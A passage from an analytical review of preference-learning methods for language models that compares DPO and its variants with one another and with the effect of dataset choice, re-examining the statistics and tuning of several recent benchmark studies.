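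Broader collections have larger totals. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) puts 51 algorithms into a single framework, OXRL, to compare them under the same conditions. They include losses for preference pairs, SFT, reinforcement learning algorithms and hybrids. Li lists 20 DPO variants, including DPO itself, and dates the other 19 to 2024, although IPO came out in 2023. TRL as a whole had more than 75 post-training methods by March 2026, according to Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0* (2026). The totals of 7, 15, 51 and 75 do not form a growth curve, because only the first two are counts of the same thing.

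Hugging Face's account of that release gives better evidence of which methods people use. In it, the company complains that "the field produces new methods faster than any of them can earn stability". It therefore divides the library into a stable part and an experimental part, and moves a method into the stable part when enough people use it to justify the work of maintaining it. In version 1.0, the stable part contained trainers for SFT, DPO, reward models, GRPO and RLOO (a reinforcement learning algorithm closely related to GRPO), along with close variants. ORPO was still experimental, and KTO was a candidate for promotion, although both dated from 2024.

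Hugging Face also compared TRL with eight other post-training tools. Of the nine, four had no ready-made preference learning, two offered only DPO, and three offered at least one other direct alignment algorithm. One of those three got its extra losses from TRL. Most developers' tools therefore support very few of the published losses.

Counting the options in training software doesn't measure data work. TRL's DPO trainer accepts any preference dataset in the right format, so researchers could publish a thousand new datasets without adding an option, whereas a new loss needs code. The count therefore makes algorithm work look busier, even if the two kinds of work are growing at the same rate.

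### Machine learning and science more widely

Wider studies of machine learning research give some idea of whether preference learning is unusual. In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2022), Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues annotated line by line 100 highly cited papers from two leading conferences, ICML and NeurIPS. They identified 59 values that the papers appealed to. The most common were performance, generalization, quantitative evidence, efficiency, building on past work and novelty.

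A paper on a DPO variant can satisfy this whole list fairly easily by building on a famous method, changing a term, and reporting a higher win rate, perhaps with less memory. But a dataset paper could satisfy most of it too. Birhane and colleagues studied the justifications given in influential papers, not how many of the papers were about algorithms, so their results are consistent with an imbalance but are not evidence of one.

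*Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021) examined which datasets machine learning papers used between 2015 and 2020. Research communities working on the same task increasingly concentrated on fewer datasets. The field as a whole concentrated on datasets from a small number of elite institutions.

Preference-learning researchers seem to have the same habit. When Liu and colleagues compared DPO variants on four starting models, they used UltraFeedback's preference pairs for two and its prompts for the other two, following the setup of Meng and colleagues. The short example at the top of Hugging Face's current DPO page also trains on UltraFeedback.

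This kind of reuse complicates the counts. If fifty teams each propose a loss and test it on UltraFeedback, the literature gains fifty algorithm papers and no data papers, even though all fifty depend on the same dataset. A small number of dataset papers is partly to be expected when datasets are good enough to share, and it doesn't show that researchers think data unimportant. Reuse also means that many losses have been tested mainly on the same prompts.

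The broadest study covers science as a whole. In *The Rising Dominance of Methods Across Science*, Krauss, Rosenfeld and Bornmann (2026) trained a classifier to recognize papers whose main contribution is a new method, then applied it to more than three million articles. The share of methods papers rose from about 20% in 1980 to 40% in 2019. It rose among both little-cited and famous papers, and in every broad discipline they examined.

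The study by Krauss and colleagues suggests that making reusable things has become a larger part of science, but it can't separate algorithm work from data work. They define a method as a technique, algorithm, procedure, tool or instrument, so a better procedure for labeling preferences would presumably count, just as a new loss would. They also name databases, alongside methods and software, as the research infrastructure that deserves more credit. The study also ends four years before DPO.

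### Papers are not hours

All these counts treat a publication, or a menu option, as one unit of work, though the amount of work behind each varies enormously. PRM800K, one of the training sets in the DPO survey, consists of 800,000 human judgments about mathematical reasoning. It counts as one entry, as does each of the many DPO variants that change a single line of code. A one-line change may have taken months of theory and failed experiments, but paper counts don't measure that either.

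Some data work never becomes a paper. UltraFeedback originally gave several rated responses per prompt, but DPO needs pairs of one chosen and one rejected response. Whoever converts the data has to decide which of the weaker responses to use as the rejected one, and this can affect training. The choice typically appears in a processing script or on a dataset page.

Work inside companies is even harder to see. OpenAI described InstructGPT's training procedure in detail but didn't release the human rankings used to train it. A company can publish a loss as an equation without releasing its data. But companies can also keep algorithms secret, and outsiders don't know how many unpublished losses they have tried. The published record very likely understates how much data work companies do. It probably also understates data work relative to algorithm work, though this is less certain.

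Many papers contribute both algorithm work and data work. The InstructGPT paper combined new human data with an adaptation of PPO, so filing it under only one heading would leave out part of its contribution. A proper bibliometric study would have to count each contribution separately and have a rule for mixed methods like β-DPO.

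## How much does the loss matter when the data are fixed?

Researchers who propose a new loss have more reason to tune it carefully than to tune DPO. Papers also use different starting models, data and benchmarks, so readers can't directly compare the improvements they report. A fairer comparison uses the same starting model and preference pairs for every loss, and tunes the settings for each one. Three recent studies attempt this on a large scale, with varying success.

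### Eight losses on the same pairs

Gorbatovski and colleagues ran the most careful of the three comparisons. They ran SFT on Llama base models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, using about 208,000 UltraChat conversations, then trained the models on about 61,000 UltraFeedback pairs with each of eight losses. DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO are pairwise, while APO-Zero, NCA (Noise Contrastive Alignment), Cal-DPO and ASFT (Aligned Supervised Fine-Tuning) are pointwise. For most losses they tried at least six values of β with up to four learning rates, and reported the best result. They repeated the comparison on Mistral 7B, and on two Qwen 2.5 models with maths data, where answers can be checked without a judge model. The experiments took 651 GPU-days.

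The table gives length-controlled win rates for AlpacaEval 2, ordinary win rates for ArenaHard, and average accuracy on six maths benchmarks, all in percent.

| Loss | Ranking | AlpacaEval 2, Llama 3B | AlpacaEval 2, Llama 8B | ArenaHard, Llama 8B | Maths, Qwen 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | – | 5.0 | 10.3 | 2.6 | 24.0 |
| DPO | pairwise | 11.4 | 26.8 | 19.0 | 32.8 |
| IPO | pairwise | 11.2 | 28.2 | 19.1 | 32.3 |
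| SimPO | pairwise | 10.6 | 27.7 | 21.5 | 31.5 |
| ORPO | pairwise | 10.7 | 28.3 | 20.9 | 32.8 |
| APO-Zero | pointwise | 10.4 | 23.2 | 17.3 | 30.8 |
| NCA | pointwise | 10.3 | 23.2 | 15.1 | 30.8 |
| Cal-DPO | pointwise | 10.6 | 23.2 | 15.2 | 31.0 |
| ASFT | pointwise | 10.6 | 20.8 | 13.5 | 30.8 |

At 3B, all of the losses roughly double the SFT model's AlpacaEval score, and the best scores only 1.1 points higher than the worst. The results are also close on an easier task, summarizing Reddit posts, where GPT-4o chose the 3B model's summary over the reference 90 to 93% of the time for seven of the losses and 87% for ASFT.

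At 8B, every pairwise loss beats every pointwise one on both benchmarks in the table and on two further measures. Of the 70 ways to split eight losses into two groups of four, this split gives the largest difference on all four measures, for a p-value of 1/70, or 0.014, the lowest this test can produce. The result doesn't depend on one lucky setting per loss. When each loss's three best settings on AlpacaEval are averaged, every pairwise loss still beats every pointwise one. The pairwise losses also all beat the pointwise ones on Mistral 7B and on maths at 14B, but not on maths at 7B.

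The choice of loss can matter, but mostly because some losses do worse than DPO. Choosing a pointwise loss lowered scores by about 5 points on either chat benchmark at 8B. The largest gain over DPO was SimPO's 2.5 points on ArenaHard, where each score has a confidence interval of nearly ±2 points. On maths, DPO had the highest average at 7B and tied with ORPO at 14B. Mistral is a partial exception to the split between pointwise and pairwise losses. With Mistral, IPO scored 15.9% on ArenaHard and SimPO 22.3%, so two pairwise losses differed by more than the two groups did on Llama.

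The type of ranking, pairwise or pointwise, mattered more than the choice between the two usual scores, the log-ratio and the odds. But Gorbatovski and colleagues also tested a score based on the forward KL divergence, from the f-DPO family of DPO variants. Its pairwise version averaged 28.4% on maths at 14B, 4.4 points below DPO and lower than every pointwise loss in the table. The table's pairwise and pointwise losses differed by only 1.5 points on average, so a bad enough score can matter more than the type of ranking.

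The ranking of the methods also depends on how much SFT comes first. When the team used only 3% of the UltraChat data, ASFT overtook both ORPO and SimPO.

### Why pairwise losses might do better

Suppose a model gives the chosen response a score of 3 and the rejected one a score of 1. With β at 1, ASFT's loss on this pair is 1.36. If both scores fall by 2, to 1 and −1, the model still ranks the chosen response higher, but ASFT's loss drops to 0.63. DPO's loss doesn't change, because it depends only on the gap between the scores.

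A pointwise loss therefore gives the model an incentive to shift all of a prompt's scores together, which does nothing for the ranking. Gorbatovski and colleagues prove this more generally. The derivatives of a pairwise loss with respect to the two scores are equal and opposite, so they always cancel. For a pointwise loss they cancel only by coincidence. (Cal-DPO contains a DPO-style term as well, but its two other terms still create the incentive.)

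In real data, some prompts have higher average scores than others. The hypothesis is that pointwise training uses some of the model's capacity to even out these averages, while pairwise training leaves that capacity for pairs the model still ranks wrongly. If the task is easy, the model has capacity for both jobs, so the two losses should perform alike. They should also perform alike if the task is very hard, because the model can't do much of either job. Pairwise losses should do better only on tasks of intermediate difficulty.

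To test this, the team trained tiny neural networks on 2,000 artificial examples and averaged each result over 1,000 runs. In one version of the data, they raised both scores for half the prompts. All the losses were equally accurate without this bias, but pairwise losses were clearly more accurate with it in networks with three hidden units. With one unit the results overlapped, and with more than four they converged. In the real 8B models, scores learned with pairwise losses varied more from prompt to prompt, as the hypothesis also predicts.

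This mechanism is plausible, but "intermediate difficulty" is loosely defined. Chat counts as intermediate for Llama 8B and maths doesn't for Qwen 7B, but both classifications come from the results they are supposed to explain. Training a much larger model on UltraFeedback would be a better test, since the advantage of pairwise losses should disappear if the mechanism is right.

### Seventeen algorithms on a 2B model

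In *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025) covered more algorithms but measured them less precisely. They trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model over 3,500 times. The abstract gives seventeen algorithms, but the introduction lists sixteen and the table of win rates has eighteen rows. The study included direct alignment algorithms, PPO, GRPO and older reinforcement learning methods. For each algorithm, they tried three values for each of three hyperparameters, after consulting the methods' developers.

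The two tasks were summarizing Reddit posts and responding to prompts from Anthropic's dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness. A 7B Gemma model compared each trained model's answers with those of the SFT model:

| Algorithm | Win rate, summaries | Win rate, helpfulness and harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75% | 68% |
| DPO | 69% | 69% |
| REINFORCE with baseline | 69% | 69% |
| IPO | 69% | 51% |
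| Best-of-N | 68% | 58% |
| PPO | 58% | 59% |
| KTO | 57% | 59% |
| Deep Q-network | 35% | 42% |

Spangher and colleagues put REINFORCE (a simple policy-gradient method from 1992) and best-of-N (a form of rejection sampling) in their top group, together with DPO, IPO and GRPO. They describe the group as consistent, but IPO hardly fits that description because its win rate of 51% is no real improvement on the SFT model.

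The order within the group means little. Each win rate comes from 200 prompts, so its standard error is a little over 3 points. If we treat two win rates as independent, they need to differ by about 9 points before sampling error becomes an unlikely explanation, and GRPO leads DPO on summaries by only 6.

The judge is a bigger problem, since Spangher and colleagues put its accuracy at 70%. If its mistakes were random, a model whose answers were always better would still win only about 70% of the comparisons. An observed 69% would then imply a true win rate of about 98%, which is hard to believe. The mistakes are more likely systematic, with the judge favoring features that training also encourages. The learned reward model was another Gemma model, so the two may well share biases.

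Most of the best configurations used a learning rate of 10⁻⁷, the lowest value tested, so an even lower one might have changed how the methods ranked. The team also ran DPO online, collecting new preferences during training, so the results provide little evidence about DPO on a fixed dataset. Still, the experiment provides decent evidence that several simple methods can match or beat PPO on a small model, and that some older methods, such as deep Q-networks, work badly.

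### Twenty losses on one maths benchmark

Li asked the narrower question of whether any variant of DPO beats DPO. Li trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B Instruct with DPO and 19 variants, using five seeds for each. The preference pairs came from model-generated answers to GSM8K's 7,473 training problems, and Li scored the results on GSM8K's test problems. The full study included about 240 runs and cost about $705 in computing. Gorbatovski and colleagues used roughly 66 times as many GPU-hours.

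DPO averaged 49.8%, with eleven variants scoring higher and eight lower. Scores ranged from 38.2% for SimPO to 53.9% for ORPO, but only SimPO's difference from DPO was statistically significant. Li concluded that loss functions are "the wrong axis" to work on and compared the result to an earlier one for GANs, a type of image generator.

The statistics can't carry that conclusion. Nineteen comparisons will often produce a "significant" result by luck, so Li applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by 19 to give 0.0026. This is a sensible precaution, but five seeds can hardly meet such a strict standard. The standard deviation of DPO's scores was 2.27 points. If a variant's scores vary as much, the difference between two five-run averages has a standard error of

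$$\sqrt{\frac{2.27^2}{5}+\frac{2.27^2}{5}} \approx 1.44 \text{ points}$$

With eight degrees of freedom, a difference must be about 4.3 standard errors, or 6.2 points, to pass the corrected threshold. ORPO's scores varied less than DPO's, but Welch's t-test, which Li used, has fewer degrees of freedom when the variances are unequal. ORPO therefore needed a lead of about 6.3 points, and its lead of 4.1 fell short. To have an 80% chance of passing, a variant would need a true advantage over DPO of nearly 8 points.

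Li overstates the design's power, giving it as 80% for effects of 1 point or more. Li equates 1 point with 0.8 standard deviations, but it is only 0.44 of DPO's standard deviation. Even for an effect of 0.8 standard deviations, five seeds per group give about 20% power without the correction and about 2% with it. An improvement of 3 or 4 points, which most developers would welcome, would probably have gone undetected.

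The same numbers suggest that the losses do differ at these settings, although the study doesn't show which ones beat DPO. Even without SimPO and AlphaPO, the two with the lowest scores, the other 18 averages have a standard deviation of about 2.4 points, while variation between seeds alone would produce about 1.1.

### The seed bug and the "1 point" estimate

Li also found a bug in the study's own code. In PyTorch, the library used for training, the component that orders the training examples has its own seed. The code never passed it the run's seed, so most of the supposedly repeated SFT and preference-learning runs were identical. In the main comparison, DPO at 1.5B scored exactly 51.18% three times.

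Li fixed the bug and retrained five methods at 1.5B with three seeds each, plus a few at 3B, but did not rerun the 7B models or the full set of 20 losses. Li reports that 12 of those 20 losses ended training with byte-identical loss values across all five seeds, yet the test scores of all 20 vary between seeds, with a standard deviation of at least 0.6 points. The evaluation always takes the most probable next token, so identical models should get identical scores. Until this discrepancy is explained, the calculations above and any significance test on these scores are provisional.

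The bug also affects the study's most quotable result, its ranking of design choices. Li estimates that model size changes scores by about 50 points, the type of training by about 10, online versus offline learning by about 9, and the loss function by about 1. The last figure matches the 1.2-point spread between DPO, IPO and KTO at 1.5B before the fix. After the fix, the spread was 3.2 points, and every IPO run beat every DPO run. At 7B, the same three losses differ by 3.6 points. An estimate of 3 to 4 points for the loss function would fit the study's data better, and even that leaves out SimPO.

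### Do the rankings reverse at 7B?

Li ran five methods at both 1.5B and 7B parameters. At 1.5B, SFT had the highest GSM8K score and SimPO the lowest. At 7B, SimPO had the highest score (85.8%) and SFT the lowest (76.4%). Li calls this a complete reversal and attributes it to model size.

Much of it depends on how the answers are marked. The scores above use strict matching, which accepts an answer only in the expected format. Li also reports flexible matching, which is more lenient about format. At 7B, flexible matching changes the order considerably:

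| Method | Strict, 7B | Flexible, 7B | Flexible, 1.5B (before the seed fix) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 85.8% | 81.0% | 43.1% |
| DPO | 83.9% | 85.0% | 49.8% |
| IPO | 81.4% | 83.1% | 52.3% |
| KTO | 80.2% | 82.5% | 51.2% |
| SFT | 76.4% | 80.3% | 55.6% |

With flexible matching, SimPO is the weakest of the four preference losses at both sizes. The reversal between SFT and DPO is more robust, since with the same matching SFT leads by almost 6 points at 1.5B and DPO leads by almost 5 at 7B. But this comparison doesn't isolate the loss, because SFT trained on the dataset's reference solutions, while the preference losses trained on pairs of model-generated answers.

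Li fine-tuned all the weights of the smaller models but trained the 7B model with LoRA, which adds a small set of new weights and trains only those. LoRA made little difference at 3B, which suggests that it didn't cause the change. But the untrained 3B model scores 10.7% with strict matching and 62.9% with flexible matching, so the main results at that size largely measure formatting.

### Untuned baselines

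SimPO probably did poorly at 1.5B because of its settings. Li used β = 0.1, a common choice for DPO, with γ = 0.5. These values set SimPO's target gap, γ/β, at 5 nats per token. To meet it, the chosen response's tokens would have to be about 150 (e⁵) times as probable, on average, as the rejected one's. The settings that Meng and colleagues recommend, with β between 2.0 and 2.5, give targets between 0.2 and 0.75 nats per token.

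With a target so far away, the loss gives nearly the same weight to pairs that the model ranks correctly and pairs that it gets wrong. At Li's settings, a pair with a gap of 0.3 nats per token gets a weight of 0.63 if the gap is in the wrong direction and 0.62 if it is in the right one. With β = 2 and γ = 1, the weights are 0.83 and 0.60. Li writes that every variant ran with its published default settings, but SimPO's were far from those its inventors recommend. SimPO's 11.5-point deficit is therefore weak evidence against the loss itself.

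Gorbatovski and colleagues show how much the training setup and tuning can change a comparison between losses. ORPO in its original one-stage form scored 14.8% on AlpacaEval 2 with Llama 8B, against 23.4% for DPO. When the team ran SFT first as a separate stage, ORPO scored 24.1%. Neither ORPO nor ASFT originally had a parameter β to scale the scores in the loss. Adding and tuning one raised ASFT's AlpacaEval 2 score at 8B by 8.3 points, more than the average difference between pairwise and pointwise losses. On summarization with the 3B model, it raised ASFT's win rate by 43.4 points.

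DPO needs tuning too. Its best β was 0.003 for Llama 8B on chat, 0.01 for Llama 3B on chat, 0.05 for summarization, and 0.1 for Qwen 7B on maths. A team that always used 0.1 would have set β more than 30 times too high for Llama 8B on chat. If it then carefully tuned its own new loss, it could easily report an improvement that came from the tuning rather than the loss.

In *Pre-DPO*, Pan, Shen and colleagues (2025) seem to provide a good counterexample to the view that the loss hardly matters. They tuned both DPO and SimPO, using search ranges based on those of Meng and colleagues. When training started from Qwen 2.5 7B Base, SimPO scored 34.7% on AlpacaEval 2 and DPO scored 24.8%. When it started from Llama 3.2 3B Base, SimPO led by 2.6 points. But with the Instruct versions of the two models, DPO led by 0.5 and 2.5 points.

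Pan and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the data. The base models trained on the original UltraFeedback pairs, in which the shorter response is on average 47% shorter than the longer one. For the Instruct models, the team built new pairs from each model's own responses, and the average gap was only 22 to 30%. SimPO divides by length, so it should help more when lengths vary more. If this is right, how much the loss matters depends on the dataset. But the starting models also differ, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of length.

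A simpler possible explanation is that DPO was undertuned on the two base models, where SimPO won, even though the study took tuning seriously. For both models the best β for DPO was 0.005, the lowest value in the search. Gorbatovski and colleagues searched down to 0.001 and found a best value of 0.003 for Llama 8B, where SimPO led DPO by less than a point on AlpacaEval.

### What automated searches find

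Another way to estimate how much room for improvement is left is to try many losses. In *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models*, Lu, Chan and colleagues (2024) tried about 100 written by GPT-4. GPT-4 proposed each loss as code, then the team trained a 7B Gemma model with it and gave GPT-4 the resulting score before the next proposal. The score came from MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn questions for which GPT-4 marks the answers out of 10.

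The best loss found in the search scored 7.978 on MT-Bench and DPO scored 7.888, a difference of 0.09. Hugging Face's official version of the same DPO model scored 7.810, so two models trained with the same loss differed by 0.078. On AlpacaEval 2, the loss that did best on MT-Bench did worse than DPO, with a length-controlled win rate of 11.4% against 12.8%. This is expected when a search picks the highest of 100 noisy scores, because the highest score is usually due partly to luck.

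Lu and colleagues instead gave the name DiscoPOP to a loss that ranked sixth among the seven discovered losses they listed for MT-Bench but did well on their other tests. With $u = \beta\Delta$, where Δ is the gap between the two log-ratios, it is

$$\big(1-\sigma(u/\tau)\big)\log(1+e^{-u}) + \sigma(u/\tau)\,e^{-u}, \qquad \tau = 0.05$$

DiscoPOP's loss combines DPO's logistic loss with an exponential loss, using a sigmoid to switch from one to the other as the gap grows. DiscoPOP scored 14.8% on AlpacaEval 2, 2 points more than the team's own DPO model but about the same as the official DPO model, which scored 14.7%. On summarization, DPO was slightly ahead on three of four measures.

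The loss is 0.85 at $u = 0$, where training starts, and rises to about 0.88 before it falls, so the first steps tend to push a pair in the wrong direction, towards the rejected response. With β at 0.01, the model sometimes never recovered. In a test on film reviews, it got stuck writing mostly negative reviews when the goal was positive ones. Despite this defect, the loss matched DPO at the β used in the search, 0.05, so the exact shape of the curve probably doesn't matter much.

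The search could have missed better losses. Every candidate ran with the same hyperparameters, which penalizes any loss that needs a different learning rate, and most of the best candidates were blends of familiar curves. Pan and colleagues improved results by changing the reference model instead. They train a model once, then restart from the beginning with the trained model as DPO's reference. This raised length-controlled AlpacaEval scores by an average of 2.5 points over tuned baselines. The method doubles the training, but in the two cases they checked, running DPO for twice as long gained less or lowered the score.

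*Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization* (2024) describes a later search that selects losses on simulated robot tasks and only then applies them to language models, so the final test can't influence the selection. *EvoRank* (2026), which covers losses for search-ranking systems rather than language models, reports that the possible gains were smaller than the noise in any evaluation fast enough to guide the search.

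The closest successor to DiscoPOP works on reinforcement learning. In *From AI Assistant to AI Scientist*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3 Pro propose 63 variants of GRPO and trained a 1.5B maths model with each. The best variant raised a weighted average of six maths benchmarks from 47.8 to 52.5. That score is probably inflated, because the search used the same average to choose which variants to develop further. About 3.3 of the 4.6 points that Xia and colleagues report also come from AIME 2025, a competition with 30 problems, where the number that the model solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 8 to 13.

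## How much do the data matter when the loss is fixed?

In his mid-2024 Interconnects post counting TRL's loss functions, Lambert also claimed that switching between popular preference datasets normally changes results more than switching between algorithm variants. He inferred this from his paper with Ivison and colleagues, which compared 14 datasets. In his example, DPO on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, which he considers noisy, raised the average score of a Llama 2 13B SFT model by 1.3 points. He then gives a gain of 2.9 points for UltraFeedback and 1.2 for switching from DPO to PPO on the same data. He doesn't make clear whether the 2.9 is measured from the SFT model or the first DPO model, so the better dataset was worth either 1.6 or 2.9 points, more than PPO's 1.2 in both cases. But another data change, adding more reasoning prompts, brought no reliable gain.

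The claim depends on which datasets count as popular. Including one very bad dataset widens the spread between datasets, just as including a few weak pointwise losses widens the spread between losses.

### Five datasets under one recipe

Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues ran a larger test in *When Data Is the Algorithm* (2025). They put Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B through the same SFT, then trained each model on five open preference datasets with identical settings, making one pass through the data with a length-normalised version of DPO. They averaged scores on 14 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, instruction following, maths and code.

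TuluDPO is the mixture used for Tülu 3, and it contains much of UltraFeedback. The ORPO mix is named after the ORPO loss but also works with DPO. HelpSteer2 contains human ratings that NVIDIA collected. Code-Preference-Pairs pairs working code with versions that contain deliberately inserted bugs. The last two columns of the table are for a filter explained below.

| Dataset | Size | Llama 8B | Qwen 7B | Llama 8B, filtered | Qwen 7B, filtered |
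|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | – | 50.1 | 56.6 | – | – |
| TuluDPO | 273,000 pairs | 54.0 | 59.6 | 54.9 | 60.5 |
| ORPO mix | 44,000 pairs | 52.1 | 58.5 | 53.0 | 59.1 |
| UltraFeedback | over 60,000 prompts | 51.4 | 58.4 | 52.9 | 59.0 |
| HelpSteer2 | 10,700 prompts | 50.4 | 57.0 | 51.4 | 58.6 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | over 55,000 pairs | 50.2 | 58.1 | 50.6 | 58.8 |

For Llama, preference training did almost nothing or added as much as 3.9 points, depending on the dataset. Djuhera and colleagues repeated the comparison on six more open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. TuluDPO came first on all eight models, and the gap between the best and worst datasets ranged from 1.9 to 5.2 points. Second place is less certain because, for the six extra models, the scores of UltraFeedback and the ORPO mix are swapped between the summary table and the detailed tables.

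The averages also hide some large trade-offs. Code-Preference-Pairs raised Llama's score on HumanEval, a coding benchmark, from 57.9% to 70.7%, the best of the five. It also lowered the score on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, from 55.0% to 45.1%. It ranked low overall partly because only two of the 14 benchmarks test coding.

The biggest problem with the comparison is that the datasets differ in size. With one pass through the data and 128 pairs per step, TuluDPO gets about 2,130 training steps, while HelpSteer2 gets about 83, assuming one pair per prompt. HelpSteer2 may have done badly because its pairs are poor or because the model had hardly begun to train. Training on equal-sized samples would have separated these explanations. The comparison is still the right one for someone deciding which dataset to download, since size is part of what they get.

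TuluDPO had two other advantages on Llama and Qwen, because both the training settings and the SFT data came from the Tülu 3 recipe. Nobody tuned β or the learning rate for the other four datasets, and a lack of tuning also makes comparisons of losses unreliable. But TuluDPO also led on the six other models, which had their own SFT data and published settings, so these advantages are a less likely explanation for its first place. The size of its lead is harder to trust because the scores have no error bars.

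### Pairs with disputed labels

Djuhera and colleagues also scored both responses in every pair in the datasets with FsfairX, a reward model based on Llama 3 8B. In four of the five datasets, the chosen response got the higher score in only 70 to 80% of pairs. Agreement was higher for the code pairs, where one of the two programs has a bug.

This doesn't mean that 20 to 30% of the labels are wrong. Some pairs are near-ties, and UltraFeedback reports that people agreed with its labels only 59 to 68% of the time. FsfairX also makes mistakes, and it isn't fully independent because its training data included UltraFeedback.

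Removing the disputed pairs still raised the average for all five datasets on both models, by 0.5 to 1.5 points (last two columns of the table). The filtered runs had fewer pairs and therefore fewer training steps, so dataset size can't explain these gains.

The next step was to build a better mixture, UltraMix, from all five datasets:

1. Llama 3.3 70B graded every prompt. The team kept pairs with a good or excellent prompt that was harder than "very easy", provided that FsfairX agreed with the label.
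2. They dropped pairs whose chosen response scored in the bottom quarter of its dataset. For the code dataset, they kept only the top fifth.
3. They removed duplicate prompts, which left 170,000 pairs.
4. This mixture did worse than TuluDPO on code and instruction following, so they added 17,000 maths and code pairs.
5. They added another 3,000 pairs that ask for information or reasoning, with only average prompts but high-scoring responses.

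The 170,000-pair version beat TuluDPO by 0.2 points on Llama and 0.9 on Qwen. The final version, with 190,000 pairs, beat it by 2.1 points on Llama, 2.5 on Qwen, and 1.1 to 1.9 on the other six models. The final version is 30% smaller than TuluDPO and cut Llama's training time from 11 to 8 GPU-hours.

Some of this gain may come from fitting the benchmarks. The team chose the last two additions after seeing where the first version had fallen short, then measured the improvement on the same 14 benchmarks. Testing on new benchmarks would be a better check for this than testing on new models.

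It is also hard to tell which step caused the improvement. Djuhera and colleagues credit the last 3,000 pairs with an improvement across all benchmarks, but their breakdown of sources implies a larger change to the dataset. Between the last two versions, the number of pairs from TuluDPO rose by about 12,000, while the number from UltraFeedback fell by about 9,000. Removing duplicates again may have replaced UltraFeedback responses with TuluDPO ones.

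A much simpler recipe achieves part of the gain. Llama scores 54.9 and Qwen 60.5 when trained on TuluDPO with the disputed pairs removed and nothing added, at least as good as with the 170,000-pair mixture. Applying only that filter to all five datasets together gives 51.7 and 57.8, less than unfiltered TuluDPO. There are no results for an unfiltered mixture of the five, so mixing the datasets, rather than filtering them, may have lowered the scores.

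### Does the chosen response matter most?

These filters reward several things at once: clear prompts, correct labels and good chosen responses. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, tried to isolate the features of a pair that help. (This is a different team from the one behind *Pre-DPO*.)

They began with theory. Suppose the chosen and rejected responses to a prompt come independently from two distributions, $p_c$ and $p_r$. The policy that minimises the DPO loss is then

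$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \left(\frac{p_c(y \mid x)}{p_r(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

For any two responses $y$ and $y'$, the data contain $y$ as the winner in proportion to $p_c(y)\,p_r(y')$ and $y'$ as the winner in proportion to $p_c(y')\,p_r(y)$. The loss is lowest when the model predicts these proportions, which requires β times each log-ratio to equal $\log(p_c/p_r)$ plus a constant. DPO therefore behaves as if the reward for a response were the logarithm of how much more common it is among chosen responses than among rejected ones.

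If β is 1 and the rejected responses come from the reference model, the formula reduces to $p_c$, and DPO just imitates the chosen responses. Pan and colleagues conclude from this case that the quality of the chosen responses limits what DPO can achieve. They expect the rejected responses to matter less, because two sets of rejected responses can differ greatly and still give similar ratios wherever chosen responses are common.

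The experiments started from Tülu 3 8B after SFT. A reward model ranked five responses to each of about 42,000 UltraFeedback prompts, from "best" to "worst". The team then trained on different combinations of chosen and rejected responses and averaged the results over three seeds. With the worst response always rejected, improving the chosen one from "low" to "best" raised the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score from 25.8% to 36.5%. With the best response always chosen, changing the rejected one from "high" to "worst" raised the score only from 33.6% to 36.5%.

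The first of these changes is a good test of Lambert's claim because Gorbatovski and colleagues used the same benchmark to test an 8B Llama trained on UltraFeedback. Their scores spanned 1.5 points across four pairwise losses and 7.5 across all eight losses, compared with 10.7 here. The comparison is rough because the SFT models differ and Pan and colleagues deliberately made some of their data worse.

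Improving the chosen response while the rejected one stays the same also widens the gap between them, so this test can't separate the effect of the chosen response's quality from the effect of the gap. Another experiment varied quality and gap more independently. The scores in the table come from the reward model, and higher is better.

| Training pairs | Chosen score | Gap | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
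| Good chosen, wide gap | −2.98 | 3.54 | 33.0% |
| Same chosen, narrower gap | −2.98 | 1.92 | 31.6% |
| Poor chosen, wide gap | −5.15 | 3.45 | 24.3% |
| Fairly good chosen, wide gap | −3.56 | 4.51 | 29.2% |
| Same chosen, narrow gap | −3.56 | 1.34 | 28.4% |
| Very poor chosen, narrow gap | −6.59 | 1.49 | 21.3% |

With the gap near 3.5, raising the chosen score by about 2.2 added 8.7 points. With the same chosen responses, widening the gap by 1.6 added 1.4 points. Per unit of reward, raising the chosen score added more than four times as many points as widening the gap. In the lower half of the table, the ratio is about nine to one.

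The source of the rejected responses still mattered. When Pan and colleagues mixed in 10% on-policy data, in which the rejected responses came from the model being trained, the score rose from 34.5% to 39.4%. This 4.9-point gain was larger than any they got by making the rejected responses worse. The same change added only 1.9 points when the chosen responses were poor.

They also considered an extreme case in which every rejected response comes from the current model and the chosen responses stay fixed. For small β, DPO then reduces to SFT on the chosen responses plus a KL penalty. This is because the log-probability gradients of a model's own samples cancel out on average, so pushing down on those samples has almost no effect. In their experiments, this form of DPO scored 37.6% and plain SFT scored 35.8%.

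### Learning from weak responses

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) started from the same model and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, they argue that a model can learn from the difference between two responses even if both are worse than what it already writes.

A toy experiment shows the effect. Llama 3.2 3B Instruct uses an average of 5.9 bold section headings per response. SFT on responses with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. DPO on pairs in which a response with three headings is preferred to one with two raised it to 81.1, and nearly every word became a heading. Reversing the pairs lowered the average to 1.1, and pairs with equal numbers of headings left it at about 6. The model had learned to use more headings rather than to use three. Nothing in the preference pairs indicated when to stop adding headings, which is a risk with this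 kind of training.

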